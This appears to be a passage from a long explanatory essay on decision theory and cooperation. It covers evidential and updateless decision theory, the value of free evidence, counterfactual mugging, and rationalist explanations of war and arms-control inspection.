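Partial knowledge can also end cooperation. Suppose Ann hears a rumour about Ben's choice that is right nine times out of ten, whichever choice he made. After a rumour that he cooperated, she puts the chance that he did at 96 per cent if she cooperates and 75 per cent if she defects. After a rumour that he defected, she puts the chance that he cooperated at 25 and 4 per cent respectively. Either rumour reduces d, the difference between the two chances, from 0.5 to 0.21, which is too low for cooperation. In this example, Ann stops cooperating once rumours are more than about 82 per cent accurate.

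### If Ben could see her defect

Ann can exploit what she learns because Ben cannot respond. Suppose instead that they meet in every period. Ben always chooses first, Ann sees his choice before making hers, and he sees afterwards whether she paid. They cooperate until someone defects and then stop for good. Ann cooperates if her discount factor δ is at least 1/3, as in the ordinary repeated game. Ben has no incentive to defect, because Ann would see it at once and withhold her payment. Ann's early knowledge of Ben's choice now helps them cooperate, and neither has to believe that their decisions are correlated.

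At δ = 0.9, Ann would lose a future worth 18 to her if Ben caught her defecting, so a 6 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter her, provided that he never raises a false alarm. If he can't catch her at all, the players can rely only on correlation, which her early learning has removed.

In a single meeting, it would help if Ben could see, before he chose, whether Ann was going to learn his choice. She would then stay ignorant, because she would expect 1.25 by doing so and would get 0 by arranging to learn his choice.

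### Turning down a free look

Ann might refuse to look at Ben's choice even if nobody could see her do it. If she looks, she will defect, so she gets 3 if he has cooperated and 0 if he hasn't. She expects 1.25 from cooperating, so her decision depends on how likely she thinks he is to have cooperated, given that she looks. If she regards looking as a way of defecting, she puts that chance at 25 per cent, expects 0.75 from looking, and refuses. If her looking is no evidence about his choice, the chance stays at about 75 per cent, so she expects 2.25 and looks. She is indifferent when the chance is 5/12, or about 42 per cent.

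Philosophers have debated the same refusal in Newcomb's problem. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms adds a free peek into the closed box and supposes that the predictor is equally reliable about players who have this option. An evidential decision theorist who peeks will take both boxes whatever she sees. She therefore treats peeking as a sign that the box is empty, and refuses to peek. Good's theorem about free observations fails under evidential decision theory.

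Wells (2020), in *Evidence and Rationalization*, calculates what looking costs a player when the predictor is right 60 per cent of the time. A player who looks will take both boxes and expects 0.4 × $1,001,000 + 0.6 × $1,000 = $401,000, while one who takes the closed box without looking expects $600,000.

Critics often count this refusal against evidential decision theory. Wells thinks the objection is not decisive, because causal decision theory has a similar problem. Maher (1990) showed that causal decision theory can also recommend against a free observation if an agent knows she will follow the theory afterwards. Causal decision theory never recommends against a free observation if she can control her later choices.

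Wells instead bases his objection on cases in which evidential decision theory allows an agent to look before choosing. In his Switch Problem, a predictor has tossed a coin to decide which of two boxes holds $100. She has also set a red and a green switch based on the coin toss and on which box she expects Sue to take. Sue can look at one switch before choosing. Evidential decision theory will require her to take box A if she looks at the red switch and box B if she looks at the green one, whether the switch is on or off. Sue expects $50 from taking either box without looking and from looking at either switch, so the theory permits all four options.

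Sue can therefore decide in advance which box the theory will require her to take. Wells thinks no acceptable theory would let an agent manipulate its requirements like this. The objection does not apply to the player who refuses to peek in Newcomb's problem. She also knows that looking would change what the theory requires of her, but the theory requires her not to look.

Some causal decision theorists have tried to preserve the value of free evidence by revising their theory. In *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*, Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023) defends a version that forbids any act an agent would have reason to abandon once she had decided on it. In his example, a subject may bet on whether a hidden coin lies heads up. The experimenter has left it heads up if he predicted that she would first look at another coin. Once she has decided not to look, looking would be worth about 4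 cents more to her than not looking, so the theory forbids not looking. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz proves that, under seven assumptions, this theory never forbids looking at free evidence.

One assumption is that the final choice is not evidence about the state of the world. This assumption fails in the correlated dilemma, where Ann's cooperation is evidence of Ben's. Looking at the information there hurts only a player who would otherwise have cooperated. A causal decision theorist loses nothing by looking, because she defects with or without the information.

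*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives two conditions under which free evidence cannot hurt an evidential decision theorist, provided she also updates and chooses rationally:

- Each possible finding is as probable if she looks as it is if she acts without looking, whichever act she takes.
- Given the finding and her act, looking makes no further difference to how well she is likely to do.

If Ann regards looking at Ben's choice as a way of defecting, looking breaks the first condition. The chance that Ben has cooperated is then 25 per cent if she looks and 75 per cent if she cooperates without looking.

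### Evidence about the correlation itself

Players could also learn how strongly their decisions are correlated. Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, asks when evidential decision theorists would want such evidence. ("EDT" is short for evidential decision theory.)

He makes what he calls a "no prediction" assumption. Suppose Ben can observe O, which may be anything except his own choice and its effects. Ann must think O equally probable whichever action she takes, so that for any two of her actions X and Y,

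P(O | X) = P(O | Y).

The same must hold for every pair of players. Finnveden also assumes that decisions are correlated only because the players may follow similar procedures. These assumptions exclude Christiano's reciprocity, in which one player predicts the other and responds. They also exclude the fast learner, because Ben's choice affects what Ann sees.

In Finnveden's main example, Ann and Ben face the usual dilemma but do not know whether d is 0.5 or 0.1. Each can pay a small fee for a test that reveals which. Compared with defecting, cooperating gains a player 3d − 1 on average, which is 0.5 if d is 0.5 and −0.7 if d is 0.1. The test lets them cooperate if d is 0.5 and defect if it is 0.1, whereas without it they must make the same choice in both cases.

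| Chance that d is 0.5 | Average d | Gain without the test | Gain with a free test | Most a player would pay for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.14 |

In the first two rows, both players would defect without the test, so learning makes cooperation possible. In the last row, they would cooperate without it, and the test lets them avoid cooperating when the correlation is too weak. Both want the test in every row if it is cheap enough.

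Ann and Ben may also both want to test if they disagree about the odds. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that d is 0.5, while Ben thinks the chance is 50 per cent. The plan to test and cooperate only if the result is good is worth 0.05 to her and 0.25 to him, so both accept it if the test costs less than 0.05. If the test costs between 0.05 and 0.25, only Ben would gain. Finnveden suspects that their decisions about testing would then no longer be analogous.

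Their disagreement also lets them bet. If Ben instead pays only when the test shows that d is 0.1, Ann's expected gain rises to 0.17 and his stays at 0.25, before subtracting the cost of the test. Finnveden does not consider this specific to correlated decisions, because people with different beliefs can bet on anything.

Ann's test might be to investigate whether Ben makes decisions much as she does. It could also be to think more about how to judge correlations when she already knows all the facts about them both. Finnveden is less sure that his analysis covers this second kind of test, because standard probability theory deals poorly with uncertainty about logic and philosophy.

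### Why such evidence does not reduce influence on average

If learning always reduced d, players who kept investigating would eventually stop cooperating. Finnveden proves that evidence of the right kind does not do this. Let T and F be the possible results of a test. Ben's chance of cooperating if Ann cooperates is an average over the two results:

P(Ben cooperates | Ann cooperates) = P(T | Ann cooperates) × P(Ben cooperates | Ann cooperates, T) + P(F | Ann cooperates) × P(Ben cooperates | Ann cooperates, F).

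The same equation holds with "Ann defects" in place of "Ann cooperates". Under the no-prediction assumption, the result is equally probable in both cases, so P(T | Ann cooperates) and P(T | Ann defects) are both simply P(T). Subtracting one equation from the other gives

d = P(T) × d(T) + P(F) × d(F),

where d(T) and d(F) are Ann's influence on Ben given each result. The test may raise or lower her influence, but on average it stays the same. In the second row of the table, for example, it is 0.3 before the test and becomes 0.5 or 0.1 with equal probability.

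This also explains why the test can't hurt players in the symmetric game. A player cooperates and gains 3d − 1 if that is positive, and otherwise defects and gains 0. Spreading d out around the same average can raise the expected gain but never lower it, for the same reason that a free observation helps a lone decision-maker.

The proof fails if the evidence is Ben's own choice or one of its effects, because Ann then thinks the result is more likely if she takes one action than if she takes the other. The rumour that was right nine times in ten reduced her influence from 0.5 to 0.21, whichever choice it reported, and knowing Ben's choice for certain reduces it to 0. Players who want to know how much they can influence each other must therefore leave the influenced player's choice and its effects out of the evidence.

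### Helping the player who can influence you

Influence can run in only one direction. In another of Finnveden's examples, Ann, Ben and Carol can each give up 1 so that one of the others gains 3, or give up 2 so that both gain 3. Ann has an influence of 0.5 over Ben, Ben has the same over Carol, and Carol has the same over Ann, with no influence in the other direction.

Ann should help Carol, who can influence her, rather than Ben, whom she can influence. If Ann helps Carol, that is evidence that Ben likewise helps Ann, who can influence him, so she gains 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 on average. If she helped Ben instead, that would be evidence that he helps Carol, which is worth nothing to Ann. Ben and Carol reason in the same way, so each player helps the one who can influence them.

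Such one-way influence can arise when players learn some choices but not others. Finnveden imagines players in a circle who can each pay $1 to give $10 to the neighbour on their right. Before choosing, each learns whether that neighbour has paid, except that a randomly chosen player goes first and receives a random report. A player therefore has little influence over the neighbour on her right, whose choice she has probably seen. But only the neighbour on her left can give her money, and she hasn't seen that neighbour's choice, so she still has reason to pay. By contrast, Ann's early learning ended her cooperation with Ben because he was the player whose help she wanted.

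The circle of three also affects what players want to investigate. Suppose each influence of 0.5 is really an even chance of complete influence or none, independently of the others. For 0.1, a player can find out which is true of any one of the three links. Each player first settles on a full plan, including what to do after each result. Ann can compare these plans:

| Ann's plan | Ann's expected gain |
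|---|---|
| Help Carol without any test | 0.5 |
| Test her own influence over Ben and help Carol only if it is real | 0.15 |
| Test Carol's influence over her and help Carol only if it is real | 0.9 |

If Ann tests her own influence over Ben, she saves half her payments. But if Ben follows the same plan, he helps her only when he also has influence over Carol, so Ann loses half of what she would have received. If Ann instead tests Carol's influence over her, and Ben likewise tests Ann's influence over him, he helps her whenever her choice affects his, and she still saves half her payments.

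A player should therefore investigate who can influence her rather than whom she can influence. In the symmetric game, one test answers both questions. Finnveden calls the conclusion "quite wild" and says it still puzzles him. He works it out only for this example and conjectures that it holds in larger groups. He also doubts that it would hold without the no-prediction assumption, since a player in Newcomb's problem surely wants to know how good the predictor is.

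Finnveden compares the situation to a market. If Ann has influence over Ben, his help is worth more to her, just as if she had a stronger taste for what he sells. Traders can allocate goods better when they learn who values each one most. Other information only changes how much each trader's goods are worth, which is neutral on average for people who don't mind risk and harmful to those who do. Finnveden suggests that traders might do best to fix their bargaining power before they investigate, but he has not shown this.

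### How learning can still do harm

These results assume that players can choose a plan and keep to it. A player who reconsiders after learning something may choose differently, and Finnveden describes several ways this can hurt that player or the players they hoped to cooperate with.

Learning can change the correlations themselves. Suppose Ann and Ben start with d = 0.5, and each can study a subject that will make them think less alike, lowering d to 0.1. If both study it, they stop cooperating, and each loses an expected gain of 0.5. The proof does not rule this out, because it concerns the influence Ann now has over Ben's choice, and her later choice may be correlated with different people's choices. This breaks the second condition in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, because studying changes what her cooperation indicates.

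Ann's later self may also come to resemble strangers and start helping them. Ann has no reason to want this beforehand if her present choice is no evidence that they will help her. For the same reason, Finnveden argues, she would want any successor she designed to act on her present correlations rather than its own. Evidence about who can influence her is therefore useful to Ann only if it bears on both her present and her later choices. Her later self will have no reason to act on evidence that concerns only her present choice, and she has no reason now to seek evidence that concerns only her later one.

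Players can also learn too much about their bargaining positions. Suppose Ann and Ben are in the situation of the mutual-aid pact, each equally likely to be the helper, but cannot sign anything. Each considers a plan to help if able. With d = 0.5, Ann expects to gain 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.75 and lose 0.5, so the plan is worth 0.25 to her. Once she learns that she is the helper, she knows that Ben can do nothing for her and that she would only lose 1 by helping him. Learning who the helper is can therefore end their cooperation at any time before the helper has helped.

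Knowledge may also give a player more power to act against other players' values. Finnveden worries less about this if the player's correlations and her view of her bargaining position stay the same, since she will then use her new abilities much as she would have wanted before. If either changes, the added power can make matters worse. For example, a player who already wants to leave a deal may discover how to get out of it.

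A player might also avoid learning because others could notice that people like her seek information and respond in ways that hurt her. The no-prediction assumption excludes this possibility, although such reactions cause much of the harm from information in ordinary games.

Finnveden concludes that, under the no-prediction assumption, new evidence does not hurt an evidential decision theorist if it leaves her correlations unchanged and doesn't tell her too much about her bargaining position. Unlike the result about average influence, this is a conjecture. It rests on his list of ways learning could do harm, which he does not show to be complete. He thinks a player could avoid the harm from changed correlations by continuing to help those with whom her earlier self was correlated, but he has not worked out an exact procedure. He expects the problem of learning too much about one's bargaining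 position to be easier to solve, though he knows of no neat solution.

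## Does fixing a policy before learning restore cooperation?

Ann and Ben's plan to help each other without a contract was worth 0.25 to each of them, but it lost that value when one learned that she was the helper. They would avoid that loss if each chose a plan based on her beliefs before learning, then followed it without reevaluating it, whatever she learned. Such a plan is called an updateless policy.

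### Paying after the coin has fallen

The standard example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor tells a player the rules and tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks her for $100 and gives her nothing in return. If it lands tails, he pays her $1,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid after heads.

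Before the toss, a player who would pay after heads expects 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450, and one who would refuse expects nothing. A player offered a contract to pay would therefore sign it. But if she has signed nothing and sees the coin land heads, she can no longer win the $1,000, and paying only costs her $100. Under both causal and evidential decision theory, she should refuse. The predictor can foresee this, so she would have received nothing after tails either.

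The predictor does not have to be very accurate. If he is right with probability a about both payers and refusers, a payer expects 500a − 50 dollars and a refuser expects 500(1 − a) dollars. Paying is the better policy when a is above 0.55.

Ann is in the same position when she learns that she is the helper. If she follows an updateless policy, she helps anyway.

A player who refuses to pay can still be consistent. If she foresees her refusal and expects nothing from the game, she never makes a plan that she later breaks. Philosophers call this sophisticated choice. It leaves her $450 poorer on average than a player who would pay, but that average includes a case she now knows did not occur. The dispute is over whether the earlier value of planning to pay gives her a reason to pay now. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests treating that reason as a separate consideration,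 something like "cooperating with your past self", which a person can accept without changing her decision theory.

### Choosing the whole plan

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) described what later became known as updateless decision theory. He asked what a decision-making program should output when its answer may matter in more than one place. In his version of the mugging, the prize is $10,000. The program's answer to "heads" matters both when the predictor asks for the money and when he forecasts what the program would do. The program gives each case its original probability of one half, so a policy of paying is worth $4,950. After seeing heads, it still counts the tails case because its answer affects the outcome there.

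The later version that McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out chooses answers to all possible observations together. For each mapping f from observations to actions, the program computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where M(f, E) is the probability of history E if the program follows f, and U(E) is the utility of that history. It finds the best mapping and then applies it to whatever it observes. Choosing everything together helps when the answers have to fit each other. If two copies of a program receive the numbers 1 and 2, and win a prize only by pressing different buttons, a single plan can tell copy 1 to press the left button and copy 2 the right.

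An updateless policy could also rescue the one-shot dilemma in which Ann finds out Ben's choice before making her own. Suppose that adopting a cooperative plan makes her 75 per cent confident that he cooperates, compared with 25 per cent if she plans to defect, and that a plan to copy him is as good a sign as a plan to cooperate regardless:

| Ann's plan | Chance that Ben cooperates | Ann's expected payoff |
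|---|---|---|
| Defect whatever she learns | 25% | 0.75 |
| Cooperate whatever she learns | 75% | 1.25 |
| Copy what Ben has done | 75% | 1.5 |

Under the best plan, she uses what she learns so that she doesn't pay a defector. The plan also gives Ben a reason to cooperate if he thinks there is more than a one-third chance she will keep to it. But once she has seen him cooperate, she could save 1 by defecting, and he would never find out.

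### What a fixed policy gives up

Soto (2024) argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that a player cannot have all the benefits of both learning and a fixed policy. Suppose the predictor uses a mathematical fact instead of a coin, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is even. A player who expects this game has a reason not to let the digit affect what she does, but knowing it might help her in other decisions.

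If she could list the relevant situations in advance, there would be no conflict, because she could use the digit to answer a quiz question and ignore it when the predictor asks for money. Usually she cannot do this, and often she does not know what she might learn. She also cannot learn everything first and then decide which facts to use, because that decision would depend on what she had learned. A player who has seen heads would decide that the result of the toss was relevant.

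One reply is that an updateless player doesn't need to stay ignorant, because her policy can include acting on information wherever her earlier self would have wanted her to. In an example from Wei Dai, balls are drawn without replacement from an urn that starts with five red and five white ones. Before each draw, a program states the probability that the next ball will be red, and a logarithmic rule rewards accurate forecasts. The best policy, averaged over every order in which the balls could appear, is to state the share of red balls among those that remain. That is 5/10 at first and 4/9 after one red ball, the same as a player who updated her beliefs would say. On this view, information can hurt a player only if she would use it in a way that her earlier self would have rejected. An updateless player could even accept the free peek into Newcomb's closed box, because she would leave the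 $1,000 behind whatever she saw.

Soto accepts that updateless players can learn. The trade-off he describes is whether to let a future act depend on a future discovery. The earlier self must decide this using only what she knows at the time. If her beliefs are badly wrong, she commits her better-informed later self to a bad policy. No rule gives the right answer for every set of starting beliefs, and players who start from different beliefs may adopt plans that clash.

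This answers the claim that updateless players must fear knowledge, but it leaves open how often the earlier self will choose badly. One proposal is that a player should ignore observations, such as how a coin lands, but always act on the results of her own calculations. Thinking harder would then never harm her, though she would lose the game about pi. Soto doubts that the line between the two kinds of information is sharp, or that other players would respect it. It is also unclear which kind of player would do better in the long run. An updateless player in effect bets on her starting beliefs, and wins or loses a lot depending on whether they are right. A player who responds to what she sees avoids the worst outcomes, but others can exploit her. Soto is writing about superintelligent AI systems, and he thinks it less than 50 per cent likely that most of them would converge on the same degree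 of updatelessness.

### Keeping to an old prior

A player's prior is the probabilities she starts with. Demski (2026), in *Coherent Care*, defends updatelessness but considers its need for a prior a real drawback. He judges a decision procedure by how much it earns on average when put into a problem. By that test, updateless decision theory gives the best procedure for any problem in which the player's beliefs match the actual frequencies, but someone has to supply the prior for each problem. Causal and evidential decision theory earn less in problems like the mugging, but they need only the player's current beliefs (and, for the causal theory, her beliefs about what causes what).

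*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) shows how much a player can lose by following a fixed prior. Suppose the predictor returns every week with the same offer, each time based on the same coin toss. The player's prior still gives heads and tails equal weight, so she pays every week for the same reason she paid the first time. After a year she has paid $5,200 because of a single toss that she saw land heads.

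A prior can also leave out something important. *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare (drive straight on) or swerve. Alice gets 0 if only the other driver swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if they crash. The other driver moves first, but he can predict her policy. Alice assumes that he will swerve if he predicts that she will dare regardless, and dare if he predicts that she will give way, so she adopts a policy of always daring. It doesn't occur to her that some drivers dare whatever they predict until she sees this one dare.

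A closed-minded player would keep to her policy. An open-minded one asks how probable she should have thought such reckless drivers at the outset, had she thought of them, and switches to the policy that would have been best given that prior. She does not raise the probability because she has just seen a driver dare. Her expected payoffs, judged from the outset, are these:

| Revised prior chance of a reckless driver | Always dare | Swerve if he dares | What an open-minded Alice does |
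|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.5 | −1 | Dares |
| 20% | −2 | −1 | Swerves |
| 50% | −5 | −1 | Swerves |

The policies are equally good at 10 per cent. In the first row, open-minded Alice dares even though the driver in front of her is already daring, which shows that she has not gone back to responding to whatever she sees.

Her open-mindedness lets others exploit her. In the second row, an ordinary driver who understands her can dare deliberately to make her think of reckless drivers and give way. She could protect herself by refusing to revise her policy whenever revision would let someone exploit her, but she would then always dare and expect −2 instead of −1. Macé and colleagues show that a player cannot always both follow the best policy under her revised prior and avoid this kind of exploitation. They prefer following the best policy.

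They do not say how she should choose the revised prior. Under one popular rule, she keeps the relative odds of the possibilities she already knew. If she thought one possibility three times as likely as another and now gives 20 per cent to a third, the first two get 60 and 20 per cent. Critics object that a new possibility may itself be evidence about the old ones. One of the proposal's originators adds, in a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, that a player may also revise her prior after reflecting on how people should set priors. The more such revisions she allows, the harder it is for others to rely on her policy. Macé and colleagues accept that an open-minded player might want to commit permanently if others could predict a fixed policy more easily, which is one source of the pressure to commit early.

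### Bargaining between hypotheses

In *Geometric UDT*, Demski (2025) proposes a different safeguard. His example is an AI system that thinks people are equally likely to value puppies or rainbows and can soon find out which. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The best plan is to find out and then make what people want, which has an expected value of 95, compared with 50 for always making rainbows.

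But suppose that, whichever of the two they value, people care just as much about what the system would have done had they valued the other. Always making rainbows is then worth 200 if people value rainbows and nothing if they don't, or 100 on average. Following the evidence is still worth 95 on average. An updateless system would therefore make rainbows even after learning that people want puppies.

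Demski suggests treating the two hypotheses as parties to a bargain. Among the plans that give each party at least what it would get if the system updated on the evidence, the system picks the one that maximises the product of the parties' gains. In the example, no plan makes both hypotheses better off than following the evidence does, so the system makes what people turn out to want.

A commenter objected that if the hypotheses really give both cases equal weight, rainbows are the right choice because they take fewer resources to produce. Demski answered that the even odds represent ignorance about what people truly value, and a good plan should serve those values whatever they are. But if people do value rainbows, this guarantee leaves them with 100 instead of 200. The method also stalls if any two hypotheses assign exactly opposite values to outcomes, because any gain under one is then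 an equal loss under the other, and the product of the gains can never rise above zero.

The bargain can also undo the cooperation that updatelessness was meant to protect. If "heads" and "tails" are separate parties in counterfactual mugging, paying costs the heads party $100, so it vetoes the plan. The "Ann is the helper" party would veto the mutual-aid plan in the same way. A player keeps such plans only if she does not divide her hypotheses by the fact she is about to learn. In *Coherent Care*, Demski takes up this point and now lets the division depend on which facts bear on what the player cares about. A player who wants money only in the actual world may refuse to pay. One who is certain of her values from the start is fully updateless. He says he has not worked out the details.

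### Would a player choose to become updateless?

A player who follows an updateless policy may not want to give it up. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when agents that can redesign themselves keep their properties. Their theorem, as summarised in *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, is that an updateless agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its prior is coherent and it knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. No real agent knows all these consequences, and *Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to replace this requirement with a condition on how the agent learns.

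Other players would not necessarily want to become updateless. In an example from Finnveden, Alice and Bob each deploy an agent to play a prisoner's dilemma for them. Each agent can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice and Bob can each choose an agent that always defects or an updateless one that follows evidential decision theory, and neither can see what the other has deployed. Two updateless agents would almost certainly make the same choice. Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will deploy the updateless agent, and she sees no link between her choice of agent and anything that he or his agent will do.

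Alice's updateless agent would cooperate, because it would treat its own choice as evidence about Bob's updateless agent. It would expect 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4 from cooperating and about nothing from defecting. But Alice does not regard her choice of which agent to deploy as evidence about Bob's side, so she expects $5 from him on average whatever she deploys. An agent that cooperates would cost her $1 and gain her nothing, so she deploys the one that defects. If Bob reasons the same way, they both get nothing, although two updateless agents would have earned $9 each.

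Finnveden notes that the updateless agent would be much the better choice if both agents could see what the other side had deployed. Bob's updateless agent would then refuse to pay a defector, and so would Alice's:

| Alice deploys | Agents cannot see each other | Agents can see each other |
|---|---|---|
| The updateless agent | $4 | $4.50 |
| The agent that always defects | $5 | $0 |

Fixing a policy before learning may restore cooperation even if agents are poor at recognising defectors. Suppose an updateless agent recognises a defector with probability t and never mistakes another updateless agent for one. Deploying a defector earns Alice 5(1 − t) dollars on average, and deploying the updateless agent earns her 4 + 0.5t, so she does better with the updateless agent when t is above about 18 per cent.

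Alice's belief that her choice tells her nothing about Bob's is just as important to the result. If she thought that deploying the updateless agent made Bob more than 10 percentage points more likely to do the same, she would deploy it even if nobody could see it, because the expected gain would exceed the $1 it costs. The correlation has to be between the people choosing the policies, at the time they choose, and correlation between the agents they might deploy is not enough. A commenter on *Towards a New Decision Theory* raised a similar case, in which two people design AIs for a single prisoner's dilemma with hidden source code. The commenter thought that people who would defect should build AIs that defect, and proposed that an AI should do whatever its creator would have wanted.

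Ann's plan to copy Ben therefore gives him a reason to cooperate only if he believes she has adopted it and will keep to it. If he cannot check, she would do best to let him believe this and then defect, and he knows it. She can still have a reason to adopt the plan if she thinks adopting it is evidence that he will cooperate. But the plan then depends on the same correlation as before and adds only protection against what she learns later.

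## When do hidden defection and early learning lead to conflict?

When cooperation fails in the running example, each player gets 0, as if the two had never met. In a conflict, they can do worse, because they spend resources to harm or coerce each other. Wars and arms races are conflicts. False alarms in a cartel can set off price wars, but these are mostly not conflicts, since the firms only go back to competing. Conflict needs its own explanation because fighting uses up a player's resources, whereas defecting saves the resources that helping would have used.

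### Why would rational parties fight?

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states do not agree on the outcome they expect from a war and save the cost of fighting. In his example, two people have $100 to divide. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so fighting is worth $30 to each. Both would therefore prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

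Let p be A's chance of winning, and let c_A and c_B be the costs of war to A and B as shares of the stake. Both sides prefer peace if A gets a share between p − c_A and p + c_B, assuming that neither side likes gambling and that the stake is divisible. Fearon doubts that indivisible stakes explain many wars, because states can pay each other, link one issue to another or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that the real obstacle in such cases is that one side may break the agreement. For example, two claimants to a throne could draw lots for it, but the loser might fight anyway.

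Fearon finds two explanations more convincing. One side may have private information and a reason to lie about it, or the sides may be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement.

Private information can cause a war. Suppose A can seize part of the $100, and B must then accept the loss or fight. Each has an even chance of winning the $100 in a war. War costs A $20. It costs B either $20 or $5, and only B knows which. B will fight if A leaves it less than $30 when its cost is $20, or less than $45 when its cost is $5. If A thinks B's cost is 80 per cent likely to be $20, taking $70 yields 0.8 × $70 + 0.2 × $30 = $62 on average, whereas taking $55 yields $55 for certain. A therefore takes $70, which leads one time in five to a war that both could have avoided.

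B cannot prevent the war just by saying that fighting would cost only $5, because B would say so whether or not it was true. Mobilising troops is more convincing, but often only because it creates a real risk of war. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Such warnings had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

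Better information on one side doesn't solve this problem. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. But Russia would not have believed Japanese claims about the quality of their troops, and Japan would have made winning harder by revealing its plans.

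### Agreements that one side will break

War can also occur when neither side has secrets. Fearon compares two states to gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of future punishment doesn't deter them, because a dead partner cannot retaliate. In the $100 example, suppose whoever attacks first wins 75 per cent of the time. Attacking first is then worth $55 to either side, and no split gives both that much. If the first attacker wins only 65 per cent of the time, attacking first is worth $45, so neither side gains by breaking an even split. Fearon thinks that first-strike advantages rarely cause wars by themselves, but they leave fewer agreements that both sides would keep.

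He gives more weight to shifts in power. Suppose A's chance of winning a war is 30 per cent this year and will be 70 per cent from next year. The discount factor is 0.9 a year, and war would do each side damage worth twice the annual value of the disputed benefits. In units of that annual value, attacking now is worth 7 − 2 = 5 to B and 3 − 2 = 1 to A. If B could keep 60 per cent of the benefits for ever, B would get 6 and A would get 4, so both would be better off. But next year A will be strong enough to demand 90 per cent, and nothing can stop it from doing so. Even if A gives up everything this year, B can expect only 1.9 from peace, which is less than 5, so B attacks.

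In this account, B fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger, rather than an attack. A might avoid the war by giving up some of the sources of its new strength.

### Attacking a rival that may be arming

A state can also gain power by secretly building weapons. Suppose attacking a rival now is worth 0.4 to a state, while waiting is worth 0.5 if the rival is not arming and 0.2 if it is. If a is the probability that the rival is arming, waiting is worth 0.5 − 0.3a, so the state attacks when a is above 1/3. A state that thinks its rival is 40 per cent likely to be arming will therefore attack, even though the rival is probably not arming.

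A warning can have the same effect. Suppose the state thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival is arming, so it would wait. Its spies then raise an alarm, which they do 60 per cent of the time when a rival is arming and 20 per cent when it is not. The state now puts the chance at 43 per cent and attacks. More than half of the attacks that follow such alarms hit a rival that was not arming.

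But the rival also responds to how well the state can see. Suppose the rival gets 0.5 if it stays unarmed in peace and 0.7 if it arms without being attacked. If the state attacks, the rival gets 0.4 if it is unarmed and 0.3 if it is arming. Unless arming is visible, both sides randomise in equilibrium, as in the inspection game between the buyer and her supplier:

| What the state can observe | Rival arms | State attacks | State attacks an unarmed rival | State's payoff | Rival's payoff |
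|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% | 67% | 44% | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| The spies' alarm | 14% | 23% | 16% | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Everything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An alarm can lead the state to attack a rival that has not armed, but the possibility of an alarm also discourages arming, and both sides do better than when the state sees nothing. If the state sees everything, it attacks only a rival that arms, so the rival does not arm.

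In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) reach a similar conclusion about preventive war. They argue that most large, rapid shifts in power result from military investment. When a state's decision to invest is perfectly visible, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace prevails. When investment can remain hidden, a state may hope to finish a weapon before its rivals find out, and those rivals may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

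### Why not let inspectors in?

A state that is not arming could prove it by admitting inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that such a state often refuses because inspectors would also learn how to attack it. An agreement needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it learns to attack than keep the peace.

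In the example, the rival expects 0.43 when the state sees nothing, so it would concede at most 0.57 for peace. Suppose full inspections would raise the value of an attack from 0.4 to 0.55 by revealing where the rival is weak. The rival can still keep the peace by conceding slightly more than 0.55. If inspections would raise the value to 0.6, the rival refuses them because keeping the peace would then require conceding more than 0.57.

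Coe and Vaynman prove that, without this trade-off, the parties could always find an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. Their result qualifies Debs and Monteiro's by showing that hidden arming leads to war only if the inspecting side cannot commit not to exploit what it learns. Their model assumes that inspections may miss cheating but never raise a false alarm, so an agreement in the model cannot collapse by mistake.

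They compare the theory with several negotiations:

| Weapons | Could rivals monitor them without inspections? | Did inspections seem dangerous? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships between the world wars | Yes | Not needed | Treaties without inspections |
| Air and land forces between the world wars | No | Yes | No agreement |
| Missiles under SALT I, a US–Soviet agreement | Yes, by satellite | Not needed | Agreement without inspections |
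| Intermediate-range missiles, 1980–83 | No | Yes | No agreement |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1985–87 | No | Less than before | INF Treaty with inspections |
| Iraq's weapons programmes, 1990–2003 | No | Yes | No agreement, then war |

Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, but a factory that made civilian aircraft could soon make bombers. Britain opposed inspections between the wars partly because they would have shown how few military supplies it had, which its First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Seeing this, France might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

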